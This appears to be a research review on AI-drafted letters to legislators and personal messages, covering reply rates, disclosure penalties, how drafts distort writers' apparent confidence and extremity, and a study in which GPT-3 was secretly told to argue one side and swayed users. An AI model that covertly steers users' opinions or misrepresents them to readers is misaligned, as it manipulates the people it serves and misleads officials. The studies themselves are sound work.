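Most of the clues suggest that the writer is unfamiliar with the district, whether that writer is a person or an AI. The students' letters, like the AI ones, carried invented names. A resident who signs an AI draft knows the district and can add local details, such as the street where a pipe burst. John Kaehny, who runs the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, pointed out to Gothamist that a malicious campaign could get around the check on names by taking them from a voter database.

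Formal style is the only clue here that might reveal the resident's use of AI, but it could mislead the legislator about her. If she lives in that less affluent district and used AI because she finds writing hard, he would take her for an outsider and ignore her, even though she is the sort of constituent he was trying to hear from.

### What a reply measures

Kreps and Kriner treated replies as a sign of credibility. Earlier researchers had sent legislators emails under Hispanic, Black or Muslim names and taken lower reply rates as evidence of discrimination. By the same logic, a busy legislator would not answer a message that was "clearly robotic or nonsensical".

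Reply rates are a reasonable but limited measure of whether offices believed the letters, because offices can reply to letters they doubt. One legislator who heard from Rebecca Johnson wrote back that he or she agreed about the Second Amendment, was confused about the name, and would like to meet in person. Asking to meet was also a fairly good way to check whether the letter was fake. More than four in five of the student letters got no reply, which doesn't show whether anyone believed them.

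Experiments that ask officials to judge a letter-writer come closer to measuring belief. In MSUToday's *Ask the expert*, Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, describes one he ran with Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan. They showed elected local policymakers an email for or against raising the minimum wage. Policymakers who disagreed with the email rated its writer lower on all five measures, which included sincerity, understanding of the issue and whether the message looked like a form letter. So officials discount letters partly according to whether they like the conclusion, and they may be quicker to suspect a hidden drafter behind a letter they disagree with than behind one they welcome.

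Some versions of the email summarised and cited a study that supported the writer's position. Policymakers gave the writers of these versions more credit for understanding the issue, and the citation did not worsen the results on the other measures. But a citation is much weaker evidence that the writer understands the issue when AI can supply it. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had people draft public comments with and without a language model, and found that the model made writing easier but did not improve their understanding of the policy.

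An unanswered letter can still have an effect. The former congressman who wrote about the experiment for The New Republic recalls that his briefing memos before a vote usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls. A staff member who never answered an AI-written letter could still have added it to such a tally, but Kreps and Kriner did not measure tallies or votes.

### From mail to votes

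Other field experiments did measure votes. Bergan studied a New Hampshire campaign in which constituents emailed legislators to support smoke-free workplace bills. The emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. Legislators received only about three emails each, but each legislator represents only about 3,000 people, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Writing Your Representatives*. Its author thinks most of the emails were probably form letters.

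Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, ran a similar test in Michigan in 2011, on a bill that would require schools to have anti-bullying policies. They randomly assigned legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents. A consulting firm phoned people on behalf of a nonprofit that supported the bill, described the bill, asked whether they would urge their legislator to vote for it, and put those who agreed straight through. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

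More calls did not increase the effect. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests this is because state legislators rarely hear from constituents on most issues, so a handful of calls may be enough.

In one respect the Michigan campaign is a better guide to signed AI letters than the Cornell experiment, because real constituents made the calls. The sponsor chose the bill, the position and the timing, and told callers what to ask for. Each caller gave up a few minutes at most, yet the calls changed votes, so legislators evidently respond even when constituents make little effort. However, the callers spoke for themselves, and a legislator's office could ask them questions. The Michigan experiment shows that prompted contact from real people can work, but it did not test what happens when AI makes those people sound more informed or more worried than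 they are.

Even taken together, the two sets of results don't show that AI letters could swing votes on abortion or guns by 12 points. Bergan expects smaller effects on well-publicised, polarised issues, which describes most of the Cornell topics. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post that favours such campaigns, calls the evidence weak because it covers only two state legislatures and one bill in each. Members of Congress were already getting 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, according to a figure the post cites, so three emails would hardly be noticed there.

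Large numbers of messages may even backfire. The political scientist John Cluverius surveyed state legislators for *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017). He found that the volume of messages had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on their responses to less prominent ones. He attributes this to how little it takes to send another email, and believes legislators rely on trust instead of volume. In the Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’*, he adds that a flood of messages can look like astroturfing, organised advocacy disguised as spontaneous opinion.

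This seems to conflict with the Michigan result, since the anti-bullying bill was not prominent either. The two findings are compatible if the first few contacts help and further ones do nothing or do harm. The group with 65 calls did show a weaker effect than the others, but not significantly so. If this explanation is right, a sponsor gains less from sending one legislator thousands of AI letters than from getting a few convincing ones to each legislator before an obscure vote. But Cluverius did his survey before language models could vary every message. If volume backfires because legislators recognise a campaign, letters that don't resemble one another might not backfire.

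Wynes, Kotcher and Donner (2021), in *Can citizen pressure influence politicians’ communication about climate change?*, tested emails from real constituents asking Canadian members of parliament to post a supplied message about climate change on Twitter. Only one member posted the text, according to The Conversation's *Tweets, emails or hand-written notes*. The test was demanding because a member could accept the point and put it in other words.

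Sponsors who speak in their own name may do no better. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports four experiments with professional lobbyists in two state legislatures, which found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. Together with the Michigan result, this fits the idea that an interest group gains by having constituents make its case. The comparison is loose, because the bills and the measures differed and the lobbyists met each legislator only once or twice.

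### The complaint about wasted time

Daniel Linville, who chairs the technology committee of the West Virginia House of Delegates, objected to being made an unwitting subject and said that the professors had not answered his questions. The Intermountain columnist who relays his complaint calls the legislators "victims". Many state legislators have day jobs and share a few staff or have no help with constituents. The experiment, which depended on their replies, gave them work on behalf of fictitious people.

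Kreps and Kriner acknowledged the ethical problem of deceiving people, and the university gave the design an extra review before they began, as Gothamist reports. They argued that the threat made the study necessary. Russian agents had used fake social-media accounts in the 2016 election, and in 2017 millions of automated comments had reached the Federal Communications Commission. Officials caught the comment campaign because few of the comments were unique, a weakness that a language model would remove.

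After a public row over their own emails to British MPs, Campbell and Bolet set out three conditions for such experiments in *Measuring MPs' responsiveness* (2021). The research must be important, other methods must be inadequate, and the burden on politicians and their staff must be minimal. There is a strong case that the Cornell experiment met the first condition, and a decent case that it met the second, since legislators who knew about the test would have read their mail differently.

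The burden on legislators depends on how it is counted. If each of the roughly 5,300 replies took five minutes, the experiment used about 440 hours of official time, plus the time spent reading the letters. Averaged over all the legislators, replying took under four minutes each. Few would call that heavy, but the work fell mostly on those who answered their mail, and some of them may now be slower to trust a real constituent.

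A study based on Bergan and Cole's design could avoid most of this. Researchers could recruit real constituents who already want to write, randomly assign them to send their own words or an AI draft they have approved, and then track the replies and votes. Legislators would still not know they were in a study, but each reply would go to a constituent who wanted one. The study would also directly test AI-drafted letters that people send under their own names, which the Cornell experiment could not do.

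### Newer models and warier readers

GPT-3 is several generations out of date. Kreps and Kriner expected mistakes like the single father named Rebecca to become rarer as models improved, and a sender who reads the draft would catch most of them anyway. Today's models should therefore leave fewer signs in the text for officials to notice than GPT-3 did.

Many legislators now also have reason to think that a computer might have written a coherent letter about school funding, which hardly any did in 2020. McCabe, in *Arguing with the machine*, refuses to treat AI-written manifestos as constituent engagement. This suspicion could widen the gap in replies if officials recognise AI letters, or lower the reply rate for everyone, including people who wrote every word themselves, if they can't. The 2020 figures can't show which is happening, because they come from legislators who weren't looking for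 AI.

Searches found no repeat of the experiment on officials using a model from 2024 or later. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich planned a follow-up on how awareness of AI changes political attitudes and communication, but they survey the public, not officials. Kreps doubts that the change will be as drastic as many fear. She told Blackwood that the step from letters to email was arguably bigger than the step from online templates to GPT-3, and that democratic institutions had adapted to email.

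## What readers think of the sender, with and without disclosure

Kreps and Kriner could count the legislators who answered a letter, but they couldn't measure what those legislators thought of the person who signed it. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar of the University of Michigan measured readers' opinions of senders in two online experiments with about 1,300 American adults. All the participants read AI-written messages, and the experiments varied only what they knew about the writer.

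### One email, four descriptions

Zhu and Molnar ran the first experiment in late 2024 and describe it in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*. They recruited 647 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant imagined getting an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a close friend, an application to work as a nanny, a data analyst's cover letter, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, and the researchers lightly edited them.

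Zhu and Molnar told one group that Alex had written the email "word by word" without AI, and another that Alex had generated all of it with a chatbot and changed nothing. They told a third group that either was possible. The fourth group, much like people reading their ordinary mail, received no information about AI. All four groups then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence, diligence and trustworthiness.

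The researchers standardised the ratings, so that 0 is the average across all participants and 1 is one standard deviation on a typical trait.

| What readers knew about the email | Average rating of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers who knew that AI wrote the email rated Alex 1.33 lower than readers who believed Alex wrote it. This disclosure penalty is very large for an experiment of this kind. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 95% of the readers who believed Alex wrote the email would have rated Alex above the other group's average. One reader in the AI group found Alex "lazy and insincere", while readers who thought Alex wrote the same words tended to find Alex kind, thoughtful or professional.

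The readers who knew nothing rated Alex just as highly as those who believed that Alex wrote every word.

### Readers who suspect nothing

Zhu and Molnar also estimated how strongly readers suspected AI. They assumed that an unsure reader averages the two possible opinions of Alex, weighting each by how likely it seems. If *p* is the chance that AI wrote the email, the rating should be:

rating = (1 − *p*) × 0.39 + *p* × (−0.94)

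The group that knew it could be either gave 0.13, which makes *p* about 19%. For the group that knew nothing, *p* is slightly below zero, which means no suspicion. Even at the upper edge of the margin of error, it is only about 6%.

About 46% of participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message to somebody in the previous two weeks. Yet on average they guessed that only 42% of Americans, and 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues, had ever done so. Zhu and Molnar conclude that even readers who knew that either a person or AI could have written the message were too generous to the sender. That is debatable, because participants reported sending AI-written or AI-edited messages on about 2 days in 14. People who use AI for some messages don't use it for all of them, so these readers' estimate of a 19% chance that AI wrote the whole email looks reasonable. Readers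 who weren't told about the possibility don't seem to have considered it.

Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 new participants and more varied messages. These included a social-media post about an internship, text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile. The pattern was the same. Molnar writes in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day penalised Alex slightly less when they knew about the AI. When they did not know about it, they formed essentially the same impressions as people who never used AI.

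This is odd because the participants in the first experiment who used AI more also believed that its use was more common among other people. They evidently didn't apply that belief to the email in front of them.

Zhu and Molnar consider several explanations. Readers might not know how well AI writes, but those who knew more about AI were no harsher. Readers might give Alex the benefit of the doubt, since a false accusation seems worse than a little gullibility. Or they might prefer to believe that people close to them write their own messages. Giving the benefit of the doubt could explain why readers who knew that either Alex or AI could have written the email judged Alex mildly. But both groups were equally uncertain about who wrote it, so this can't easily explain why readers who knew nothing were milder still, and a lapse of attention is a better explanation.

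People do suspect AI in some settings. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 31% of those who read a policy message with no stated author thought AI had written it, and 39% thought a person had. But the researchers asked them who wrote it, which itself raises the possibility of AI. The message also had no sender, whereas most people who get an email from a friend probably assume the friend wrote it without thinking to ask.

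### Why readers mark the sender down

In the second experiment, Zhu and Molnar asked readers how much time and mental effort Alex had put into the message and how accurately it reflected Alex's feelings. Readers who knew that AI wrote it gave lower scores on all three questions. Readers who had no information about who wrote it assumed as much mental effort as readers who believed that Alex did. According to Dolan, once the analysis accounted for the scores for mental effort and accuracy, knowing about the AI had no further effect on the rating. This doesn't prove that readers judged effort and accuracy first and based the rating on them, since someone who dislikes AI may give Alex lower scores on every question. But the result is what Spence's theory would predict if readers value a message partly for the effort behind it.

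Readers may rate a sender lower because they take the use of AI as a bad sign about the sender, or just because they think an AI-assisted message reveals less about the sender, good or bad. Both explanations predict a lower opinion of someone who uses AI to write a thank-you note, but they differ for a boast. A boaster who uses AI should look even worse if readers take its use as a bad sign, but no worse, and perhaps a little better, if they only think the message reveals less.

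Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this with messages from a fictional friend, John, about a neighbourhood event. Half the participants saw a label saying AI had helped write parts of the message. In the first of two studies, 119 people rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write as John did. The researchers divided the warm-person rating by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help to tell warm people from cold ones.

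Without the label, John's apology scored 0.75, as if a warm person were about three times as likely as a cold one to send it. A message in which he blamed the reader scored 0.39. With the label, both scored 0.50. Readers who knew about the AI learned nothing about John's warmth from either message, at least on this measure. (The change for the apology was statistically significant, but the smaller change for the blame was not.)

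In the second study, 280 people rated John's warmth on a scale from 1 to 7.

| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem less warm when he gave thanks or apologised, and made no significant difference when he boasted or blamed. This is good evidence that readers don't hold every use of AI against a sender's character, but weaker evidence that AI softens a cold message. The increases in warmth for the boast and the blame were small enough to be chance. Readers also rated John near the middle of the scale for both messages without the label, so there wasn't much coldness to soften.

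John's perceived competence, however, fell from 4.70 to 4.09 across all the messages. When Khadpe and colleagues asked why he had used AI, the most common answer by far was that he needed help finding the words. Very few participants took it as a sign of bad character. So readers may still think a sender is decent but less able to express it.

These readers were kinder than Zhu and Molnar's, some of whom said they would be hurt or upset. A likely reason is the label, since John had some help, while Alex had a chatbot write a thank-you note and didn't change a word. It seems plausible that partial help weakens a message as evidence about the sender, whereas having a chatbot write a whole personal message also counts against the sender.

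On the weakened-evidence account, an official who learns that AI helped write a furious letter about water bills may conclude that the resident is less angry than she sounds. He may well be right, because CiviClick's tool can make a message angrier at the client's request. The account also fits the early finding that people blame a partner somewhat less when smart replies are involved.

### Help with the text, or the whole text

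If readers care about what the sender contributed, a sender who wrote part of the message should lose less trust than one who wrote none of it. *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) compared the two. Its 547 participants read a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT, as either a work email or a social-media post. The researchers told them that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI to refine and present his or her thoughts, or that AI had written it without JT's help or oversight. Participants rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

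| Who wrote the message | Work email | Social-media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI's help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

AI's help did not significantly reduce readers' trust in JT in a work email, but it reduced trust by 0.79 points on social media. Sahebi and colleagues suggest that people expect personal expression on social media, while at work they see AI as a useful tool as long as a person supervises it. A letter to a legislator resembles both, because it makes a request to an office but is persuasive largely because it is personal.

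The penalty for wholly AI-written text was about 1.4 points in both settings. Some of that may be for not checking the message, since the description said JT had provided no oversight. A sender who lets AI write every word but reads the result carefully and agrees with it falls between the experiment's categories. Many real senders probably do this, including the residents who approve a letter from a sponsor's tool.

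The kind of help matters too. Zhu and Molnar cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher on apologies at work, in which readers were less willing to forgive senders who had used AI, but the effect was milder if the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar. A notice that a message is "AI-generated" doesn't tell readers which kind of help the sender had. Altay and Gilardi (2024), whose study of news headlines Sahebi and colleagues discuss, found that people distrusted headlines with this label because they assumed that no human had been involved. Readers may therefore judge someone who writes in a second language and admits to using AI for grammar as harshly as if the AI had done much more.

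Some participants didn't absorb the disclosure. Sahebi and colleagues checked whether people remembered who had written JT's message. About 4% got it wrong when JT had written it alone, compared with 18% when AI had helped and 22% when AI had written everything. Most of those who missed the AI thought the author was human, even though they had read moments earlier that AI was involved. Inattention may explain some of the errors. The main results left out everyone who answered incorrectly, but including them didn't change the findings.

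### When the sender is an office

Readers don't expect personal effort from every sender. A constituent probably assumes that an aide wrote her senator's letter, so legislators' replies make a useful comparison with personal messages.

Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the study of letters to legislators, tested AI-drafted replies from legislators with Maurice Jakesch in two experiments published in 2023. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) summarises them. In the first, each participant saw four replies to a constituent's query. A person had written one with AI's support, and AI had generated two others, one under strong human oversight and one on its own. The fourth was either an ordinary reply by a person or a canned one, a generic text that an office could send to anybody. Some participants knew which replies AI had drafted and others did not. All rated whether the legislator could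 be trusted.

The canned replies did poorly, and the AI replies earned significantly more trust, particularly those with more human involvement. The GovLab concludes that AI increases constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive. That conclusion is too broad, because canned replies are a weak comparison and Kreps and Jakesch themselves warned against overstating their results.

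Their second experiment compared relevant, responsive AI replies with irrelevant ones, which were a concern with the models of the time. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) notes that repetitive or otherwise poor AI output may erode constituents' trust in their representatives. Kreps later concluded that AI in political communication needs disclosure and a human who remains accountable, according to a summary of her talk at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

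These experiments are now mostly of historical interest because Kreps and Jakesch ran them when ChatGPT was new or not yet released, few constituents had knowingly read an AI-written letter, and models made mistakes that current ones rarely make. But readers still judge an AI-drafted reply against what they would have received without AI, which from a busy office is often a form letter or nothing. A legislator could judge constituents' letters the same way. If a constituent would otherwise have sent a form letter, he may learn more about her from an AI draft based on her own story, even after allowing for the AI's involvement.

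### The person and the claim

A reader who thinks less of the sender may still accept what the message says. Zhu and Molnar found that readers thought less of the sender, but they didn't measure whether readers were also less willing to believe the message.

Sahebi and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to use JT's message in forming their own opinion of remote work. For the work email, the average rating was 5.55 when JT wrote it alone, 5.46 when AI helped and 4.23 when AI wrote all of it. So participants said they would discount a wholly AI-written message as well as its sender. But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* measured opinions before and after reading, and found that AI labels did not make policy messages less persuasive.

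This may be partly because people predict their own reactions badly. The messages also differed. JT's gave one colleague's opinion, which JT might not hold if AI wrote it unsupervised, while the policy messages cited experts and relied on evidence.

If the water-bill letter came with a notice that AI wrote it, the legislator would probably think the resident put in less effort and be less sure of her feelings. Her argument about tariffs might persuade him about as well as before. The notice would therefore weaken the letter's evidence of a resident's effort and feelings, which a sponsor can't supply under its own name.

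### How far the experiments can be trusted

Participants in these experiments had little at stake. Zhu and Molnar's first participants earned a dollar each for judging a fictional person named Alex, and those who read the nanny's application weren't hiring a nanny. A real parent would read the application more carefully and might wonder about AI. Molnar told Dolan that he and Zhu were now testing whether high stakes make people more vigilant. He already sees universities as an exception, since many instructors now look for AI in everything students hand in.

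The artificial setting may also exaggerate the penalty. Participants knew almost nothing about Alex beyond one message and, in some groups, one blunt statement about AI. People judge a real friend on years of other behaviour, which one AI-written thank-you note is unlikely to outweigh. They also do not usually learn about AI use from a neutral notice straight after reading a message. They may hear it from the sender, with an explanation, or discover it by accident, which could be worse for the sender.

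All the participants were volunteers from paid online panels, and Zhu and Molnar's all lived in the United States. None of these experiments tested officials, who read mail as part of their job and have more reason than most people to ask who is behind it. The finding that readers suspect nothing is the most likely to become outdated. It held in two samples seven months apart, the second from 2025, but people might become warier after a few embarrassing discoveries.

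### The price of admitting it

In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, senders who used AI were rated higher if they didn't disclose it (0.43) than if they did (−0.94). Senders who don't disclose also keep the benefit of any polish the AI added.

By Zhu and Molnar's formula, staying silent about AI use remains the better choice until readers are certain of it, even as they grow more suspicious. If readers thought there was an even chance that AI wrote any given email, a silent sender would get about −0.28, which is worse than before but still much better than the −0.94 for a sender who discloses. To change this, something would have to be added to the formula, such as a heavier penalty for people caught hiding their use of AI, and that would require a way to catch them.

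People who wrote every word themselves would drop to −0.28 too. Sahebi and colleagues add that an opponent could exploit this by calling someone's message AI-written without evidence. Senders currently gain nothing by saying they wrote a message unaided, because readers already assume it.

People still want disclosure from others. When Sahebi and colleagues asked survey participants how important it is to disclose AI help with writing, the average answer was 5.40 out of 7. Participants also predicted that a disclosure would hardly affect their view of a text, with an average of 4.17 on a scale where 4 meant no change. The researchers call the mismatch between this prediction and the actual penalty a "disclosure paradox". But the question was about AI that helps someone write, and for that use the prediction was roughly right for work emails, though wrong for social-media posts. It was far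 too optimistic for texts written entirely by AI.

Disclosure therefore hurts readers' opinion of the sender least when the sender used a little AI on a routine work email, where readers have the least need to know. It hurts most when AI wrote all of a message that the reader takes as personal. Senders who are free to choose will mostly disclose the first kind of use and not the second.

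## What senders change and what they let through

Readers who don't suspect AI rely on the sender to have caught anything wrong in the draft. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well senders do this. Across three experiments, 2,939 people in the UK wrote down political opinions, received AI versions of them, and could edit those versions freely. Other people then read the final versions.

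### Two paragraphs from each writer

The main experiment ran in the summer of 2025 with 1,501 writers, who matched the UK census on age, gender and race. Each writer got three political propositions from a pool of 100. One proposition in the pool was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposition they got, writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

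Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's full paragraph. The researchers asked the writer to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected the writer's opinion. Finally, the writer chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

Writers edited the AI paragraph in 23% of cases, and the typical edit left about 96% of the text unchanged. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of the 4,503 cases, preferred their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI version to save effort.

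### How readers saw the writers

Next, 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 questions about the text and its writer, without being told that AI might be involved. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of each writer from the two paragraphs and called any systematic difference a distortion. They found distortions on all 29 questions. They also asked the writers how acceptable they would find each kind of change.

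| With AI, the paragraph or its writer seemed | Change in readers' ratings (0–100) | Writers' acceptance of such a change (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

AI also made writers seem more confident (+7.8), friendlier (+4.5), more optimistic (+9.6) and a little less angry (−3.7). Readers thought they were better educated and better paid. With AI, the odds that a reader placed the writer above any given level of education were 5.3 times as high. If there was a 30% chance that a reader would think the writer had a degree, AI would raise it to about 69%. For income, the odds were 4.4 times as high.

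These changes could mislead an official. Suppose the resident with the water bill is angry, unsure of the details and unable to afford the increase. After AI has worked on her letter, she will probably seem calmer, more confident and richer than she is. Seeming richer could hurt her most, because the official may be trying to work out who can't pay.

A shift of 4.5 points in how extreme someone seems is too small for anyone to notice in one letter. But all three models shifted readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every question, so reading more letters would not average out the error. An official who read letters from both sides of a dispute would think the two sides were further apart than they are.

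AI also made the writers seem more alike in confidence. Writers who seemed unsure in their own paragraphs gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Some of this difference may be chance, since a paragraph that readers happened to underrate would tend to score higher in any second version. But the standard deviation of the confidence ratings also fell, from 24.1 to 20.5. This makes it harder for a legislator to pick out the letters whose writers seem most certain.

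The amount of distortion depended heavily on what the writer gave the AI. Across the 20 questions that readers answered on a scale from 0 to 100, distortion averaged 10.5 points when the AI had only the writer's rating and 10.2 when it had the reasons. It averaged 6.0 when the AI had the writer's full paragraph and an instruction to "improve" it, and 4.8 when the instruction was to "rewrite" it. So a person who writes a whole letter and asks AI to redo it can expect roughly half the distortion of someone who types in a few reasons. Many campaign tools ask users for even less than their reasons.

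### Extreme, neutral or just polished

Other research seems to contradict the finding that AI makes people look more extreme. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. The most likely explanation is that Röttger and colleagues' writers gave the AI a position, which it then argued for fluently. People who leave more of the answer to the AI may get a balanced essay because they haven't given it a position to argue for. If so, whether AI makes people look more extreme or more neutral depends on whether they give it an opinion to work from, though neither experiment tested this directly.

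Abdulhai and colleagues also had AI revise essays that people had written in 2021, before language models were in wide use. Even when they asked only for grammar corrections, the AI changed the meaning significantly by their measure, which converts each text into numbers and calculates how far the revision is from the original. But Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) examined more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* and concluded that AI polishing keeps the core content while making style less varied. Variation in the complexity of the writing fell by 21% to 50%.

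The two results are hard to compare because a numerical measure of meaning may also detect changes in style. Readers' impressions are the more useful test for a letter to an official, and Röttger and colleagues found that those impressions changed even when the AI started from the writer's full paragraph.

### Did the writers just wave the drafts through?

The simplest explanation for so few edits is that the writers barely checked the drafts. They were doing a paid online task, and their paragraphs would not go to a minister. Röttger and colleagues accept that people might check more carefully when more is at stake.

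In 52% of the cases where writers preferred the AI paragraph, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. This is believable, since many people know what they think but struggle to put it into words. The writers also weren't indifferent to the topics, typically rating the importance of the issue at 65 out of 100. The distortions remained when the researchers left out topics that writers said they knew or cared little about.

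Röttger and colleagues also asked writers and readers the same questions about the writer, such as how confident the writer was. Readers' answers matched the writers' less closely when AI had helped. So even if a writer thought an AI paragraph expressed their view better, it could still give strangers a less accurate impression of the writer.

Both can be true because the writer and the reader use the text differently. The writer checks each statement against what they already think. They know how sure they are, so a confident tone doesn't mislead them, and they may just enjoy how well it reads. The reader has only the text to judge by, so they take the confident tone as information about the writer.

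If this explanation is right, senders are fairly good at catching statements they disagree with in a letter but poor at checking the impression it gives. Röttger and colleagues' results fit this. Their main results include the writers' edits and leave out the paragraphs that writers liked less than their own. The findings held when the researchers undid the edits and put the rejected paragraphs back, so the writers' checking can't have removed much of the distortion.

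Before the senders in the experiment saw any AI text, they had rated their agreement, listed their reasons and written a paragraph. This gave them a clear opinion and a text of their own to compare with the draft, advantages that a supporter who clicks a link in a campaign email may not have.

### Warnings, instructions and a choice of drafts

If writers let distortions through because they don't know about them, a warning should help. In a second experiment, 669 new writers did the same task. Most had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. Depending on their group, they read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, that it tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their minds, or both.

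None of the warnings significantly changed how often writers edited the AI paragraphs or preferred them to their own. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8% of them to their own. Each warned group had only 154 to 185 writers, so the experiment could have missed a change of up to about five percentage points in the editing rate.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers accept the drafts, which goes a little too far. The warning described a general tendency and didn't point to any sentence in the writer's own paragraph. A writer could believe the warning and still think their paragraph was fine. Since the average shift was only a few points, they would also have had trouble finding anything to change. A better test would use a tool that showed writers how strangers would probably see them.

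In the third experiment, the researchers tried to reduce the distortion in the AI drafts before the 769 writers saw them. They used only AI paragraphs based on the writers' lists of reasons, the kind that had made people seem most extreme in the main study. They first added 113 words to the AI's instructions, telling it that AI makes people's opinions look more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's stance. The distortion fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a drop that could be due to chance.

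The other approach used two reward models, which are AI systems trained to score text, to predict how readers would perceive the writer's stance. The first made this prediction for an AI paragraph. The second used the writer's list of reasons to make it for a paragraph written without AI. The AI produced ten versions of each paragraph, and the system picked the one whose predicted stance was closest to the writer's own, penalizing versions that seemed too extreme more heavily than those that seemed too moderate.

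This cut the distortion by more than half, to 3.4 points, but writers now preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Writers liked how the AI made them seem more confident and clear, and the selected versions reduced that boost by about 27%. Readers tend to see a confident, clear writer as holding a stronger opinion, so a draft that makes the opinion seem weaker usually makes the writer seem less confident and clear too.

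A company that sells writing assistance has a commercial reason not to make its drafts more faithful to what senders think. The sponsor of a letter-writing campaign has even less reason to make drafts more faithful, because it benefits from letters in which supporters seem more certain than they are.

All the drafts in these experiments came from models released by mid-2025. Newer models may follow instructions about stance more closely. But Röttger and colleagues suspect that the distortions arise because developers train models to produce text that people rate highly, and developers have no obvious reason to stop doing that.

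### Trust and persuasion

Röttger and colleagues then tested whether the distortions affect how 8,798 further readers behave and what they think. In the first of two experiments, 802 people played a trust game. Each reader saw a paragraph, received 20 pence, and decided how much to pass to the paragraph's author. They understood that the author would receive three times that amount and could choose how much to give back, so passing on more money showed more trust. The researchers had actually fixed the returns in advance. Readers passed on 1.56 pence more to authors whose paragraphs AI had written.

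In the second, 7,996 people gave their opinion on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI paragraphs moved their opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones did.

Nearly all of this came from the paragraphs where the AI had changed readers' impressions most. The researchers selected the 200 pairs with the largest distortions and the 200 with the smallest. In the high-distortion pairs, the AI version earned 2.49 pence more trust than the human version and moved opinions 2.87 points further. In the low-distortion pairs, it earned 0.58 pence more and was not detectably more persuasive.

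Röttger and colleagues take this to suggest that the distortion itself produces the extra trust and persuasion, but a simpler explanation may be that the rewrites were better written. The distortions were largest where the writer's own paragraph was weakest, so the high-distortion pairs probably contain many poor human paragraphs that almost any competent rewrite would have beaten. "Distortion" here also includes seeming clearer and more informative, and a clearer, more informative argument ought to persuade people more.

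Readers trusted these writers more because of qualities the AI had supplied. This is most worrying when an official has to take a resident's word for something, such as how long her tap water has been brown.

### Whether the draft changes the sender's mind

So far the AI has slightly misrepresented the sender's opinion. The draft could also change her opinion. The letter would then be accurate when she signed it, but only because her opinion had moved towards the draft.

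*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment on how an opinionated writing assistant affects the people using it. In the study, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, which they could accept with the tab key. GPT-3 produced the suggestions, following hidden instructions. In one group it was instructed to argue that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad, even if the writer had already said the opposite.

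People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue its side in their posts, even though on average they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% wholly from the assistant. Those who finished quickly followed it more closely, as they would if they were accepting suggestions to save time. But people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences still clearly favoured its side.

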